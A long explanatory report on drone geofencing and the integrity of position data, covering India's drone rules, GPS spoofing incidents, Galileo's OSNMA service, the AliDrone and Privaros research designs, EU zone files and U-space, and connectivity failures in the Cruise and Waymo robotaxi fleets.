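The ministry allowed two weeks for comments on the draft, which Infrastructure Today's *Drone Bill 2025* (2025) called unusually short. Mondaq's *The Draft Civil Drone (Promotion And Regulation) Bill, 2025* notes that several offences would allow arrest without a warrant and could not be settled by paying a fine, and warns that this could deter legitimate businesses over unintentional breaches. NASSCOM, India's technology industry association, objected to the loss of exemptions for research prototypes. Later rules would set much of the detail, including the technical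 specifications, so manufacturers cannot tell from the Bill whether they would have to build the module again. Mohol's reply ten months later still described the 2021 rules as the framework in force.

Reviving the scheme would also take more work than introducing it did in 2018. India had 38,475 registered drones at the end of January 2026. If the government issued a notice under the 2021 rules, their owners would have six months to add a module, a pinned key and a log-signing key to aircraft that may have been designed without them, or stop flying.

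## From 2018: false positions and altered vehicles

In India's scheme, as in every signed geofence, the signature protects only the boundary. Enforcement still relies on the unchecked assumptions that the vehicle's position is right and that nobody has altered the software that compares this position with the boundary.

How much this matters depends on who crosses the boundary. Someone who crosses it by accident has overlooked a zone or made a mistake, and benefits from a working check. Someone who crosses it deliberately often owns the vehicle and can alter it in private. An outsider can also cause trouble by transmitting false signals to a drone whose pilot is doing nothing wrong.

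### False signals and no-fly zones

Satellite signals are weak when they reach the ground, and the format of the civilian ones is public. Jamming drowns them in noise, so the receiver cannot work out its position. Spoofing imitates them, so the receiver reports the wrong place or time. *Above Us Only Stars* (2019), a study by C4ADS, a US non-profit that investigates security issues, distinguishes spoofing that users notice immediately from a covert kind that leads them off course. In 2013, researchers at the University of Texas at Austin demonstrated the covert kind on an $80 million yacht. The captain made slight corrections to follow what looked like the right course, but these turned the ship several degrees away from it without setting off an alarm.

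False positioning signals can hide a real violation or make a drone detect one that isn't happening. If the signals make the drone appear to be inside a distant keep-out zone, a drone that obeys its list refuses to take off or, if it is already flying, stops or lands. Signing the list doesn't prevent this, because the false information is in the position, not the list.

This effect may explain what happened in central Moscow in 2016, when phones near the Kremlin began to show their owners at Vnukovo airport, about 30 km away. CNN's *Getting lost around the Kremlin?* (2016) describes an Uber passenger who paid an extra 700 roubles because the driver's device had registered a trip from the airport. That October, Grigory Bakunov of the internet company Yandex rode a Segway around the centre for three hours with a backpack full of receivers. His map put the source of the interference somewhere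 inside the Kremlin, according to *The Kremlin Eats GPS for Breakfast* (Rothrock, 2016).

DJI's stored list included Vnukovo, so a DJI drone with that false position would have landed and refused to take off again, or stopped at the edge of the zone. Bakunov and several experts who spoke to CNN suspected that this was the purpose. The evidence is circumstantial, because Bakunov tested no drones and the agency that protects the Kremlin would not comment.

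C4ADS later searched the positions that ships broadcast and counted 9,883 suspected cases of spoofing since February 2016, affecting 1,311 vessels at 10 locations. It found that the cases closely matched the movements of Russia's head of state. Because it had looked for ships that reported positions at civilian airports, its figures cannot be used to estimate how often spoofers choose an airport over another place.

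Using this tactic near a real airport is dangerous. Todd Humphreys, a GPS security specialist at the University of Texas, told CNN that he had advised Congress against it after the White House crash of 2015. Reagan National Airport is five miles from the White House, and false signals could mislead airliners as they took off or landed.

Airliners pick up signals apparently meant for smaller aircraft. Lo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Global Incidents of Aviation Spoofing in 2024-2025*, used the positions that airliners broadcast to find spoofing around the world. They found six places in Myanmar on 1 March 2025 where the false tracks ran in circles 60 to 400 metres across, compared with 2 to 11 km for the tracks they examined over Russia. They suggest that the small circles may be aimed at consumer drones, which Myanmar's anti-junta forces tend to use.

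### Comparing sensors

A drone can check whether each new position is consistent with its own movement. A jump from the Kremlin to Vnukovo between two fixes one second apart implies a speed of 108,000 km/h, so the software can safely reject the second fix. Lo and colleagues look for similar jumps in airliner tracks. They also describe comparing satellite height with height from air pressure, because the gap between the two normally changes gradually and false satellite signals do not affect a barometer.

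Slow changes are harder to detect. Accelerometers let a drone estimate its movement without satellites, but errors in the estimate build up. A constant accelerometer error b makes the estimated position wrong by ½bt² after t seconds. With an error of 0.05 m/s², that is 2.5 metres after 10 seconds and 90 metres after a minute. A false drift of 50 metres spread over a minute could therefore be mistaken for ordinary sensor error.

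The second sensor also has to be independent of the first. DJI used the pilot's phone as a second source of position, but phones near the Kremlin also showed their location as Vnukovo airport. NASA's Safeguard ends a flight if its two GPS sources disagree, but both could accept the same false signal and agree.

Even when the comparison works, it shows only that the drone's reported position is wrong. The drone then has to respond as it would to a lost fix, for example by landing. Good sensors can therefore keep a drone from flying on under a false position, but an attacker can still ground it.

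### Galileo's authenticated messages

A receiver calculates its position from the satellites' navigation messages, which give their orbits and clock corrections, and from the time each signal takes to arrive. Europe's Galileo satellites now let receivers authenticate the messages through a service called Open Service Navigation Message Authentication, or OSNMA. It works in four steps:

1. A satellite broadcasts its navigation message and a short code, calculated from the message with a key that Galileo has not yet released.
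2. A satellite broadcasts the key a little later.
3. The receiver checks that the key belongs to Galileo's chain. Hashing each key gives the one released before it, back to a root key that carries a digital signature. The receiver verifies that signature with a stored public key.
4. The receiver recalculates the code from the message it stored. If the two codes match, the message is genuine.

Authentication codes suit zone files badly because anyone who holds the secret can forge them (Section 3). Galileo avoids this problem by releasing each key only after it has sent the codes made with that key. A forger who waits for the key is too late, as long as the receiver's clock is accurate enough to reject old messages. *OSNMA definition, status and future developments* (Simon, 2026) therefore lists time synchronisation among the requirements for receivers.

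The check needs no network in normal use. Galileo can replace its public key through the satellite signal, and the receiver verifies the new key against a stored value that should last more than ten years. The receiver holds no secrets, but it must prevent the stored values from being replaced, as with any pinned key.

OSNMA became operational on 24 July 2025. Since December 2025, all newly registered trucks and buses in the EU have had to carry a tachograph that supports it, according to the European GNSS Service Centre's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (2026). A tachograph records driving hours, so the driver may have a motive to falsify its position, much as a drone's operator may want to defeat a geofence. The European Space Agency's *Galileo vs. spoofing* (2026) explains that many receivers need only new software, so adoption elsewhere should be fairly cheap.

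The service authenticates the message but not the arrival time of the signal, and a timing error of one microsecond corresponds to 300 metres of distance. Pirsiavash, Broumandan and Kennedy describe in *OSNMA* how they tested their receiver in September 2023 at Jammertest, a Norwegian trial of jamming and spoofing. The receiver flagged forged navigation messages, but when the attackers rebroadcast genuine signals, it reported the messages as authentic while calculating a false position. The three work for Hexagon, which makes receivers and sells other anti-spoofing technology, but the result follows directly from the service's design.

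They also found that authentication was available 99.87% of the time over 24 hours on a rooftop in Calgary, but less than 79% of the time on a drive through the city's downtown, where tall buildings interrupted the signals. A drone flying between tall buildings would need a rule for when authentication is unavailable. It could keep using messages it had already authenticated, which stay useful for hours.

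The European Union's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) Service Definition Document (SDD)* (2025) does not guarantee that a position calculated from authenticated messages is authentic. It also limits OSNMA to uses where a failure could not injure anyone, unless certified systems complement OSNMA. A drone maker therefore shouldn't rely on OSNMA alone to keep aircraft away from an airport. OSNMA doesn't yet authenticate GPS messages, although Simon lists this as a planned addition.

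A second service will authenticate the signal used to measure distance. Receivers will download files containing parts of the encrypted signal, which OSNMA keys released later will unlock, according to the European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Signal Authentication Service underway*. Tests began in December 2025, and in July 2026 the centre still described the service as a future development. A drone could probably download the files before a flight, as it does with its zones, but it would then have to keep them current too.

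### Secure boot and trusted execution environments

A correct position does not help if someone has altered the software that checks it. Ruhr University Bochum's *Security Vulnerabilities Detected in Drones Made by DJI* reports that users could exploit flaws in several DJI models to override their flight restrictions, and that the company then fixed those flaws.

Secure boot extends the kind of check that PX4's bootloader performs into a chain. Each time the vehicle starts, each program verifies the next before starting it, beginning with one the owner cannot change and ending with the flight software. Secure boot can't remove a flaw from correctly signed software, and an intruder who exploits one while the vehicle is running may not need to change any stored program.

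A trusted execution environment protects a small part of a running system. ARM's TrustZone, a common version, divides the processor into a "normal world" and a "secure world". Linux and most applications run in the normal world, and the hardware blocks them from the secure world's memory. The secure world can hold a private key and sign data with it on request without releasing the key. India's higher level of key protection required an environment like this.

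A trusted execution environment lets an authority rely on a drone's signature even if it doesn't trust the drone's owner. Two research designs used this in different ways.

### AliDrone: proving where a drone has been

In *AliDrone* (2018), Liu, Hojjati and colleagues proposed that a drone record signed positions so that its operator could later prove that the drone had stayed out of a zone. They were concerned about operators such as a small business taking a shortcut or a journalist who wanted footage of a restricted place.

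Property owners register circular keep-out zones with an auditor, such as an aviation authority. Before a flight, the operator asks the auditor for the zones in the area. During the flight, the secure world reads the satellite receiver and signs each position and time, and the operator submits this record afterwards. If a property owner reports the drone's visible number, the auditor checks the record, and the operator has to prove that the drone was elsewhere. A record with gaps counts as a violation.

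The proof relies on a speed limit of 100 mph, or 44.7 m/s, which US rules set for drones. Suppose one signed position is 100 metres from the edge of a zone and the next is 120 metres from it. To enter the zone between them, the drone would have had to fly at least 220 metres, which takes 4.9 seconds at the limit. If the two positions are less than 4.9 seconds apart, the drone cannot have entered. In general, the record clears the drone if

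D₁ + D₂ > v × (t₂ − t₁)

where D₁ and D₂ are the distances to the zone, v is the speed limit, and t₁ and t₂ are the times. Unlike India's flight logs, AliDrone's record lets the auditor repeat the drone's own geofence check.

The drone needs few signed positions far from a zone and many close to one, so AliDrone adjusts how often it signs them. Liu and colleagues tested this with a Raspberry Pi 3 and a small GPS board in a car, then replayed the recorded positions through the software. On a 12-minute drive away from the edge of an airport's five-mile zone, AliDrone needed 14 signed positions, compared with 649 at a fixed rate of about one a second.

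A mile-long drive past 94 houses, each with its own zone 20 feet in radius, was harder. At its closest, the car was 21 feet (6.4 metres) from a zone, a distance that allows at most 0.29 seconds between positions. Recording two positions a second left 39 gaps in the proof, and recording three a second left 9. AliDrone left one, where the receiver missed an update 25 feet from a zone. The receiver normally updated five times a second, so the missed update left 0.4 seconds between positions, longer than the 0.34 seconds the formula allows at that distance. An innocent operator could therefore fail the audit because of one missed update.

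The table gives AliDrone's processor use as a share of all four cores. Its software ran on one core, so it could use at most 25%.

| Test | 1,024-bit key | 2,048-bit key |
|---|---|---|
| 2 signatures a second | 2.2% | 10.9% |
| 3 signatures a second | 3.2% | 16.8% |
| 5 signatures a second | 5.6% | Could not keep up |
| Airport drive | 0.02% | 0.12% |
| Residential drive | 1.6% | Could not keep up |

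The overhead is low only with the shorter key, and even India's sample permission used a 2,048-bit key. Liu and colleagues suggest using faster signature methods or signing the whole record once at the end of the flight. They calculated, rather than measured, that five signatures a second with the shorter key would use about 0.01 watts of extra power.

The design has a more serious weakness against a determined violator, because it does not address spoofing and the secure world signs whatever position the receiver reports. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that an operator could connect a false receiver, and recommend that manufacturers build the real one into the drone's electronics. The prototype also ignored height. Because the auditor would learn the drone's whole route, Liu and colleagues propose encrypting each position separately and revealing only those relevant to a complaint.

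### Privaros: proving what a drone is running

AliDrone checks a flight after it ends. At the Indian Institute of Science, Vijeev, Ganapathy and Bhattacharyya (2019), in *Regulating Drones in Restricted Spaces*, proposed a check before entry, for places that allow drones on conditions. The host, perhaps a university campus, might allow a delivery drone to use its camera for navigation but not to store or transmit the pictures. The drone checks in as follows:

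1. It sends the host its public key and certificate, and the host verifies them.
2. The host sends its policy and a random number.
3. If the drone accepts the policy, its secure world signs the hashes of its installed software together with the random number.
4. The host checks the signature, the hashes and the number, and lets the drone in.

The random number prevents the drone from replaying an old answer, as with Uptane's time server. The signed hashes, called an attestation, show that the drone has software to enforce the policy. This software runs in the normal world, and the secure world protects it from changes.

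This needs a radio link at the boundary. Vijeev and colleagues suggest that hosts set up entry corridors where drones can wait if the connection is poor, or that delivery drones load the policies before take-off. *Privaros* (Beck, Vijeev and Ganapathy, 2020) developed the second option. A modified copy of Digital Sky's server works out which hosts a route crosses and sends their policies with the flight permission. The drone then switches policies according to its GPS position, with no connection, so a false position could load the wrong policy. A host can still ask for an attestation during the flight.

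Privaros controls which programs on the drone may exchange data. To keep pictures on board, it blocks the camera program and any program that uses its pictures from reaching the network or the memory card. An earlier security add-on for the Robot Operating System, a software framework for robots, controlled only messages sent through the framework. Privaros also enforces its rules in Linux, which runs underneath the framework, so programs can't bypass them by communicating directly.

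Beck and colleagues tested Privaros on an Nvidia Jetson TX2, a small computer with TrustZone, outside a drone. Privaros raised the time for satellite status messages from 1.5 to 1.9 milliseconds, and for large blocks of data from 16.3 to 17.2. It increased the computer's power use by less than 5% in most tests and by 12.4% in the worst. Sending camera pictures through a blurring program raised the delay from 8.1 to 21.5 milliseconds. Most of the increase came from adding a program to the route, since one that passed the pictures on unchanged took 17.5. A drone moving at 15 m/s flies about 20 cm during the extra delay, so the delay is not the main obstacle.

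The test board had no flight controller, so Privaros could not steer a drone. To apply a rule that drones must stay in marked lanes, it only recorded the GPS track for later inspection. The attestation covered only the computer that runs applications, because flight controllers had no trusted execution environment. An altered autopilot could fly the drone out of its lane while the application computer passed attestation. Privaros also can't detect a separate camera clipped to the drone.

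Vijeev and colleagues acknowledged that the design benefits hosts more than drone owners, so manufacturers had little reason to adopt it without regulation. Beck and colleagues expected India's rules to give them one by requiring trusted hardware. The August 2021 rules postponed the flight-permission scheme instead.

### Accidental and determined violators

| Measure | Accidental violator | Determined violator |
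|---|---|---|
| Signed zone file | Gives the drone the issuer's zones and rejects damaged copies | Can't edit the file, but can try to falsify the position or alter the software |
| Comparing sensors | Catches receiver faults and sudden false positions | Has to make false positions change slowly |
| OSNMA | Rejects an outsider's forged messages | Can't forge messages, but rebroadcast signals can still pass |
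| Secure boot | Rejects software damaged in an update | Can't install altered software without finding a flaw |
| Trusted execution environment | Has little effect | Can't copy the key to sign false records |
| AliDrone | Does not stop a mistake, but can clear a wrongly accused pilot | Risks a penalty if somebody reports the drone |
| Privaros | Applies rules that the operator may not know about | Fails the check with altered software, but can fly in without checking in |

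A pilot who has overlooked a zone won't alter the drone, so an ordinary stored list is enough to stop most accidents, and the signature mainly ensures that the list is genuine. The other measures matter most for people between the careless pilot and someone who would build their own aircraft, such as a company that would take a shortcut if nobody could prove it. These people have a business or a licence to lose, and Privaros assumes the same of delivery companies.

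None of these measures would do much against someone prepared to commit a serious crime. In August 2018, attackers used two DJI Matrice 600 drones during a speech by Venezuela's president in Caracas. Such attackers can fly a drone without trusted hardware and ignore any request to check in. For this reason, Vijeev and colleagues exclude covert drones from their design and leave them to separate detection methods.

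## From 2019: Europe's public zone files

Europe's drone rules depend on pilots being willing to obey them. The EU asks national authorities to publish their zones in a form that drones can load, and it calls for drones to warn their pilots. India's 2018 rules, by contrast, required drones to refuse to fly without a signed permission.

Two regulations from 2019 divide the work. According to the European Commission, Implementing Regulation 2019/947 covers how people operate drones, and Delegated Regulation 2019/945 sets the requirements that the drones themselves must meet. In the open category, which covers flights that need no prior permission, the duties on zones fall as follows:

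| Who | Duty | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Member state | Publish any zones it defines, with their periods of validity, in a common digital format | 2019/947, Article 15 |
| Manufacturer | Build drones of classes C1, C2 and C3 with a function that loads the zones and warns the pilot | 2019/945, Parts 2 to 4 |
| Operator and pilot | Get up-to-date zone data before the flight and comply with it | 2019/947, annex |

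Class C0, for drones under 250 grams, has no such requirement, so many of the most popular camera drones fall outside it.

### Warning the pilot or stopping the drone

The EU calls the required function geo-awareness. *Aerospace series* (2026), the European standard EN 4709-003, defines it as a function that detects a potential breach of a zone and alerts the pilot early enough to prevent it. The standard gives manufacturers one way to show that they comply. The European Committee for Standardization (CEN) approved it in January 2026 and published it in March.

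The tests cover loading the zones, warning the pilot, and showing whether the function is working. The last matters when the drone loses its satellite fix, because Regulation 2019/945 requires a warning if poor positioning stops geo-awareness from working properly. The standard also separates advisory alerts, about something that may need a response later, from caution alerts, which need the pilot's attention at once.

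Geofencing, in the EU's sense, means the drone changes its own path to stay out of a zone without any action by the pilot. Manufacturers can choose whether to include it. A drone that has it must still have geo-awareness, and the automatic manoeuvre must work smoothly with the flight controls.

A geofence that only alerts the pilot needs a wider margin than an automatic one, and it can't stop the drone if the pilot ignores the alert. Suppose a drone flies at 19 m/s, the top speed for the lightest EU classes, and can brake at 5 m/s². With the 0.15-second delay and 3-metre position error used earlier, an automatic geofence has to act about 42 metres from the boundary. If a pilot takes two seconds to notice the alert and pull back, the drone covers another 38 metres, so the alert has to come at about 80 metres.

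### What a zone record holds

The common format began as one chapter of ED-269, a 2020 standard for geofencing equipment from EUROCAE, a European body that writes aviation standards. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) recommended that chapter to member states as a way to meet Article 15. A record in this format looks roughly like this, with invented values for a prison:

| Part of the record | Example |
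|---|---|
| Identifier and country | A short code, Ireland |
| Outline | Circle with a radius of 500 m |
| Height | From the ground to 120 m above it |
| Restriction | Flight needs authorisation |
| Reason | Sensitive site |
| Validity | 1 March to 30 November 2027, Monday to Friday, 07:00 to 19:00 |
| Authority | Name, contact details and the notice it needs |

A zone can also be permanent or apply without a weekly timetable. The drone compares its clock with a zone's scheduled times, so it would give no warning near this prison at 20:00 on a Tuesday or at any time in December.

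These times show when the restriction applies but do not limit how old a stored copy may be. Article 15 requires a period of validity for each zone but not an expiry date for the file.

A record can also attach conditions to a flight. *EUROCAE ED-269 update in support of U-Space concept*, a 2023 presentation by Dubet, who led the task force that revised the format, describes three kinds. A numeric condition sets a limit, such as a maximum noise level. A textual condition requires a particular value, such as a drone class. A simple condition, such as a ban on photography, has no value and applies whenever it is present. Software can evaluate some of these automatically, but CEN's standard only requires the drone to handle boundaries, heights and times, so the pilot has to read the rest.

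In February 2024 EUROCAE published ED-318, which replaced the data chapter of ED-269. According to EUROCAE's *Technical Specification for Geographical Zones and U-Space data provision and exchange* (2024), the old data model was written for geofencing, but U-space, the EU's planned traffic system for drones, needs a model that covers more, including airspace whose limits change at short notice. Member states had also asked for improvements once they began using the format. EUROCAE moved the data into its own standard because most of the changes had nothing to do with the equipment that ED-269 covers, which made them hard to add there.

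### A check of format, not of origin

Neither the two data formats nor EN 4709-003 appears to require a signature on the zone file. The ED-269 chapter that EASA recommended is a data model for describing zones.

For what became ED-318, Dubet listed integrity and authenticity among the requirements, but applied them to the online service that distributes the zones. The suggested method was OAuth2 or an equivalent. With OAuth2, a server gives a program a token that shows what the program may access. This protects the exchange between the two computers but does not sign the data, so a copy that later reaches the drone by phone or memory card carries no proof of its origin. The plan also included logical consistency checks, which can catch a badly formed record.

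One of the two assumptions stated in EN 4709-003 is that nobody needs to update the zone data during a flight. This matters little on short flights if the data were current at take-off. The December 2020 draft of CEN's *Aerospace series* also assumed that operators would load up-to-date data before flying, as the law requires. The final version no longer lists this assumption. The draft included requirements for updating and a test for it, while the final version covers updating in an annex of non-binding guidelines.

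The other assumption is that somebody has already verified the quality of the data by checking it against the common format. That check would catch a polygon with a missing corner but not the deletion of the prison, because the remaining records would all be well formed. Regulation 2019/945 adds that loading must not degrade the integrity of the data, which guards against damage during loading but not against a file that was already false.

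The lack of a signature does limited harm while the drone only warns the pilot. A false file can suppress an alert or trigger a spurious one, and the pilot is still legally required to know the zones. Adding a signature would be easy, but managing the keys would take more work, because each state publishes its own zones and a drone that crosses a border needs the next state's key. One European body could sign a short list of national keys, and manufacturers could pin that body's key in their drones. This would solve the problem much as the certificate chain does for drone identification.

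### Ireland's warning and EASA's test map

Ireland publishes its zones in GeoJSON, a widely used text format for map shapes. The Irish Aviation Authority's *UAS Geographical Zones* page has a notice beside the link to the file: "REFERENCE ONLY, NOT TO BE USED FOR NAVIGATION". In the same notice, the authority tells pilots to consult that file before each flight, along with temporary reserved areas and NOTAMs, the short notices that aviation authorities send to pilots.

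The warning may be there mainly to limit the authority's liability, but the instruction to check other sources also matters in practice, because a drone that loads only the zone file could miss a restriction that the authority announced in a notice. The pilot is expected to combine the sources, and the drone cannot detect that one is missing.

Since January 2026, according to Unmanned Airspace, DJI's drones with an EU class label have used only the official zone data from national authorities, instead of DJI's own map. In Ireland, the drone's only source of zones would therefore be a file marked as unsuitable for navigation.

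EASA has built an interactive map from data in the ED-318 format. It covers Ireland and Spain, works only on desktop computers, and carries a notice that operators should not yet use it to plan flights. Article 15 put a common format into law in 2019, but seven years later pilots still have no single reliable map of Europe.

### U-space: asking a service

U-space would add the online check that the public files lack. It is a set of digital services that companies provide to drone operators in airspace designated by a member state. Regulation 2021/664 makes four of these services mandatory: identification of drones over a network, geo-awareness, flight authorisation and traffic information.

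In a C1 drone, geo-awareness is an onboard function that uses stored data, while in U-space it is a service that sends the operator the zones, temporary restrictions and conditions that apply in the designated airspace. Under Article 9 of the U-space regulation, each release must show when the provider updated it, together with a version number, a period of validity or both. Article 15 of the 2019 drone regulation, which covers the public zone files, has no equivalent rule. Such a rule would let an operator notice an old copy.

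Dubet describes two ways to deliver the data. The operator's software can request every zone in a given area and period, or it can subscribe and receive changes as they happen. A subscription could bring a new restriction to a drone already in the air, a case that EN 4709-003 assumes will not arise. But it needs a working link, and the service would have to send regular confirmations, like the timestamp files described earlier, so that an operator could distinguish a lack of changes from a lost message.

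Hardly any of this exists, which is the larger difficulty. The Commission described deployment as "uneven" in February 2026. Ten member states said in a paper dated 24 November that no U-space had materialised, as Kesteloo reports in *Ten EU States Say Drone Strategy Is 20% Done*. The German aerospace research centre DLR (2026) wrote in April that Germany still had to put the rules into national law and set up the organisations to run them.

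Cost and low demand probably explain part of the delay. EASA surveyed 11 of its member states and found 2,486 active operational authorisations. Only 496 were for flights beyond the pilot's sight, which have most to gain from U-space, and 89 of those were for economically viable operations, mostly in Germany and Norway. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA issues its proposals to introduce a “U-space light” category* describes the agency's response, which was published for comment in mid-2026. States could begin with some of the four services in quiet airspace, away from cities, ports and controlled airspace. The proposal mainly relaxes the comparison of flight plans before take-off and relies instead on traffic information during flight.

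Rotterdam uses a simpler system that checks operators online before they fly. Since 26 November 2026, commercial operators have been able to fly over much of the port without air traffic control clearance if they register the flight area in the port's "Pre U-Space" system, according to PortNews' *Drones no longer need air traffic control clearance*. They register through a web application or a direct link from their own software, and the port confirms requests in the order they arrive, up to shortly before take-off. The confirmation does not load a boundary into the drone, so nothing on board keeps it inside the registered area.

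### The action plan of February 2026

Reported drone sightings closed airports in Munich, Copenhagen and Oslo in late 2025. The European Commission's *Action Plan on Drone and Counter Drone Security* (2026), dated 11 February, was partly a response. Under the plan, the Commission would work with member states to improve the availability of zone data by the end of 2026 and would establish technical requirements for a geofencing function by 2027.

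*EU eyes tighter registration, no-fly zones to tackle drone threats*, an AFP report in The Straits Times, describes the eventual aim as software that blocks drones from flying at sensitive sites. Under the plan's more cautious wording, the Commission, EASA and the member states would "assess the technical conditions" for functions that could keep compliant drones from entering such areas unintentionally. Officials told reporters that tighter controls would not stop people intent on causing trouble, but they expected the controls to make legitimate flights quicker to recognise.

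The plan also raises the possibility that a mobile network operator could, at an authority's request, cut off a malicious drone's connection or apply a geofence through the network rather than on board the drone. Neither measure would affect a drone that flies without a SIM card.

For the drone itself, the order of the two steps makes sense, because a drone that enforces bad data will block legal flights, as DJI's customers found. Signatures also matter more once the file can stop an aircraft, because anyone who can alter it can ground drones or let them fly over a prison. The plan's passages on zones and geofencing don't mention signatures or proof of origin. The plan does cite the Cyber Resilience Act, which will set mandatory cybersecurity requirements for most drones on the EU market from December 2027, but those requirements apply to products, and the zone files come from public authorities.

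So far, the legislation that has followed deals more with identity than location. EASA circulated a first draft in June 2026. DroneXL (2026) reports that it would clarify the rules on geographical zones, require registration and basic training above 100 grams instead of 250, and stop a drone with remote identification from taking off until the pilot has entered a valid operator number. This check is offline and fail-closed, but it ties the drone to a person regardless of where the drone is.

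EASA published its proposals on 18 September. Fred (2026), in *Réglementation européenne*, an article on the French drone site Helicomicro, lists what each class would need: remote identification, a tool that checks the entered data for consistency, and a standard serial number. For classes C0 to C4, the list includes a height limit but no automatic geofence around zones. The drone must either be unable to climb more than 120 metres above its take-off point, with a tolerance of 15 metres, or have a system that limits its height to 120 metres or to a value the pilot selects. If the pilot selects 200 metres, the drone still meets the technical requirement but can fly illegally high, and the pilot remains responsible for obeying the legal ceiling.

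The plan described a "possible" extension of geo-awareness to all drones above 100 grams. This would cover the light models that are not currently required to give warnings, and multiply the number of aircraft that depend on the national files.

Other parts of the plan are already behind schedule. The Commission promised a call for interest in detecting drones through mobile networks by mid-2026 but did not issue it until November, in *Commission invites feedback on deploying cellular-based dual-use drone detection capacity*. According to DroneXL, the first changes under the new drone rules will come no earlier than mid-2028, and the full framework no earlier than 2031. If the geofencing requirements arrive on time in 2027, manufacturers will have a specification to build to before any law requires them to use it.

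## From 2022: road vehicles, lost connections and emergency closures

In Europe, an authority publishes the drone zones, and the pilot, who often owns the drone, has to obey them. A robotaxi company owns the cars, sets the boundary of its service area and runs the servers, so it has little reason to tamper with its own files. So far, the problems have come from cars that stopped in traffic because they could not get an answer from the company. A newer problem is getting emergency closures to every car within minutes.

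### How a driverless car stays in its service area

An operational design domain is the set of places and conditions, such as streets, speeds, hours and weather, in which an automated road vehicle is designed to drive itself. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues the permits, and its current rules date from April 2026. Under the DMV's *Order to Adopt*, a manufacturer must identify the domain and certify that its cars cannot drive themselves outside it. That is stricter than Europe's geo-awareness, which only has to warn the pilot. The manufacturer must also list any geofencing by location or road type, and tell local authorities which public roads the cars will use and when. The manufacturer needs new approval before it adds an area, a type of road or extra hours.

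A car can do most of its boundary check before it moves because it follows lanes, whereas a drone can cross its boundary at any point and has to test every position fix against a polygon. The company can mark each stretch of road in the car's stored map as permitted or forbidden, and the route planner then searches only the permitted ones. If the shortest route for a trip is 3 km but uses a forbidden road, and the shortest route on permitted roads is 3.6 km, the planner returns the 3.6 km route. If no permitted route exists, the company can refuse the booking. None of this needs a connection once the map is on board. Driverless cars generally also match what their cameras and laser scanners detect with the stored map, so a false satellite signal should distort their position estimates less than a small drone's.

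Fog and roadworks can't be ruled out at the planning stage, so the manufacturer has to describe how the car reacts when conditions fall outside its domain. A remote driver may take over, or the car may enter a minimal risk condition, a stable stop that lowers the chance of a crash. The car may also keep going until it reaches a safe place to stop. It can do this offline if its map includes places to pull over. At 25 mph (11 m/s), with a free space every 300 metres, it would need at most about 27 seconds to reach one.

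The rules also require manufacturers to have a process for continually updating maps as streets change. If somebody else owns or leases the car, the manufacturer must not let it drive itself on public roads until it has installed every released update. This check is fail-closed, whereas under Uptane, the update framework described earlier, a car that cannot update keeps running its current software. To enforce the rule offline, the manufacturer would have to give each map an expiry date.

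For map security, the manufacturer must certify that its cars meet current industry standards for defending against cyber-attacks, intrusions and false control commands. The rule does not specify a standard or mention signatures. A company could comply by signing its maps in the same way as its software, or by using another method.

### Cruise cars that lost their server

Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On the evening of 18 May 2022 it lost contact with its whole fleet for 20 minutes, and the cars sat stopped in the street, according to internal documents reported by WIRED (the AI Incident Database has a copy of the article). Staff could not see where the cars were, talk to the passengers, or use the system for steering stopped cars to the side of the road.

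A larger stoppage followed on 28 June. Nearly 60 cars were disabled over a 90-minute period after losing contact with a Cruise server, according to internal messages seen by WIRED and quoted by SFist (2022). An eyewitness counted as many as 20 of them stopped at one junction for about two hours, according to a report indexed in the AI Incident Database. That May, a Cruise employee had written anonymously to the state's utilities commission, which also oversees robotaxis, alleging that the company lost contact with its cars "with regularity".

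The streets did not change during those 20 minutes in May, so the cars' stored maps were as good as before. The argument for stopping is that a car without a link cannot get help if it meets something it doesn't understand. But the cars stopped where they were, and the tool for moving them depended on the failed connection. A car that used its stored map to drive to the kerb would have given the same protection without blocking a lane.

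The federal road-safety regulator opened an investigation in December 2022 after reports that Cruise cars braked too hard or became immobilised, according to InsideEVs. On 11 August 2023, as many as 10 cars stopped in the North Beach district, and Cruise blamed "wireless connectivity issues", according to Autobody News' *Cruise Explains Driverless Robotaxi Traffic Fiasco in San Francisco*. This time the problem was apparently the mobile network, so a more reliable server would not have helped.

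California's 2026 rules require manufacturers of driverless cars to monitor the communication link continuously, use a redundant network and describe what the car can do if the link fails. The rules let the manufacturer choose that response. If the driving system itself fails, they ask for a controlled stop away from the travel lanes "to the extent practicable".

### Waymo cars in the power cut

On 20 December 2025 a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. This time the robotaxis run by Waymo, an Alphabet company, could still reach their operator, but too many of them sent requests for help at once.

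According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. They can do this without help, but sometimes request confirmation from remote staff. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but a spike in requests created a backlog, and some cars waited in streets that were already jammed. Waymo's director of product for driving behaviour told city supervisors that the early stages had gone fairly smoothly and that the requests mounted as the power cut continued into the evening, The Voice of San Francisco reported.

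A backlog like this can grow quickly. Suppose, with invented figures, that ten staff each need 30 seconds per request, so they answer 20 a minute between them. If the cars send 25 a minute, the queue grows by five a minute. After an hour 300 cars are waiting, and a car that joins the queue then will wait 15 minutes. The queue stops growing only when so many cars are stuck that the rest send fewer requests. A company with only enough staff for an ordinary day will have too few on a day when every car meets the same problem.

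The backlog also affected the emergency services. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that a 911 dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold on Waymo's hotline for first responders. The city's emergency department made 31 calls to that line, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that, at a state conference three weeks later, Waymo did not say how many cars had stalled but acknowledged a "small number of instances" in which they had obstructed emergency vehicles.

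Philip Koopman, who studies self-driving vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. The distinction is fair, although the software did decide when to request confirmation. Waymo said it had set up the confirmation checks out of caution during its early deployment and was now refining them to match its current scale.

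Waymo paused the service during the power cut, told the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves. Afterwards it began to send the whole fleet information about regional power cuts, so that the cars could cross dark junctions more decisively. A car still needs a connection to receive this information, but one message can then replace a question at every junction. Waymo also promised to improve its emergency procedures and its training for first responders. At the hearing in March 2026 it apologised, and it agreed with city officials that companies relied too much on first responders to move disabled cars, according to the SFCTA, the county's transportation authority.

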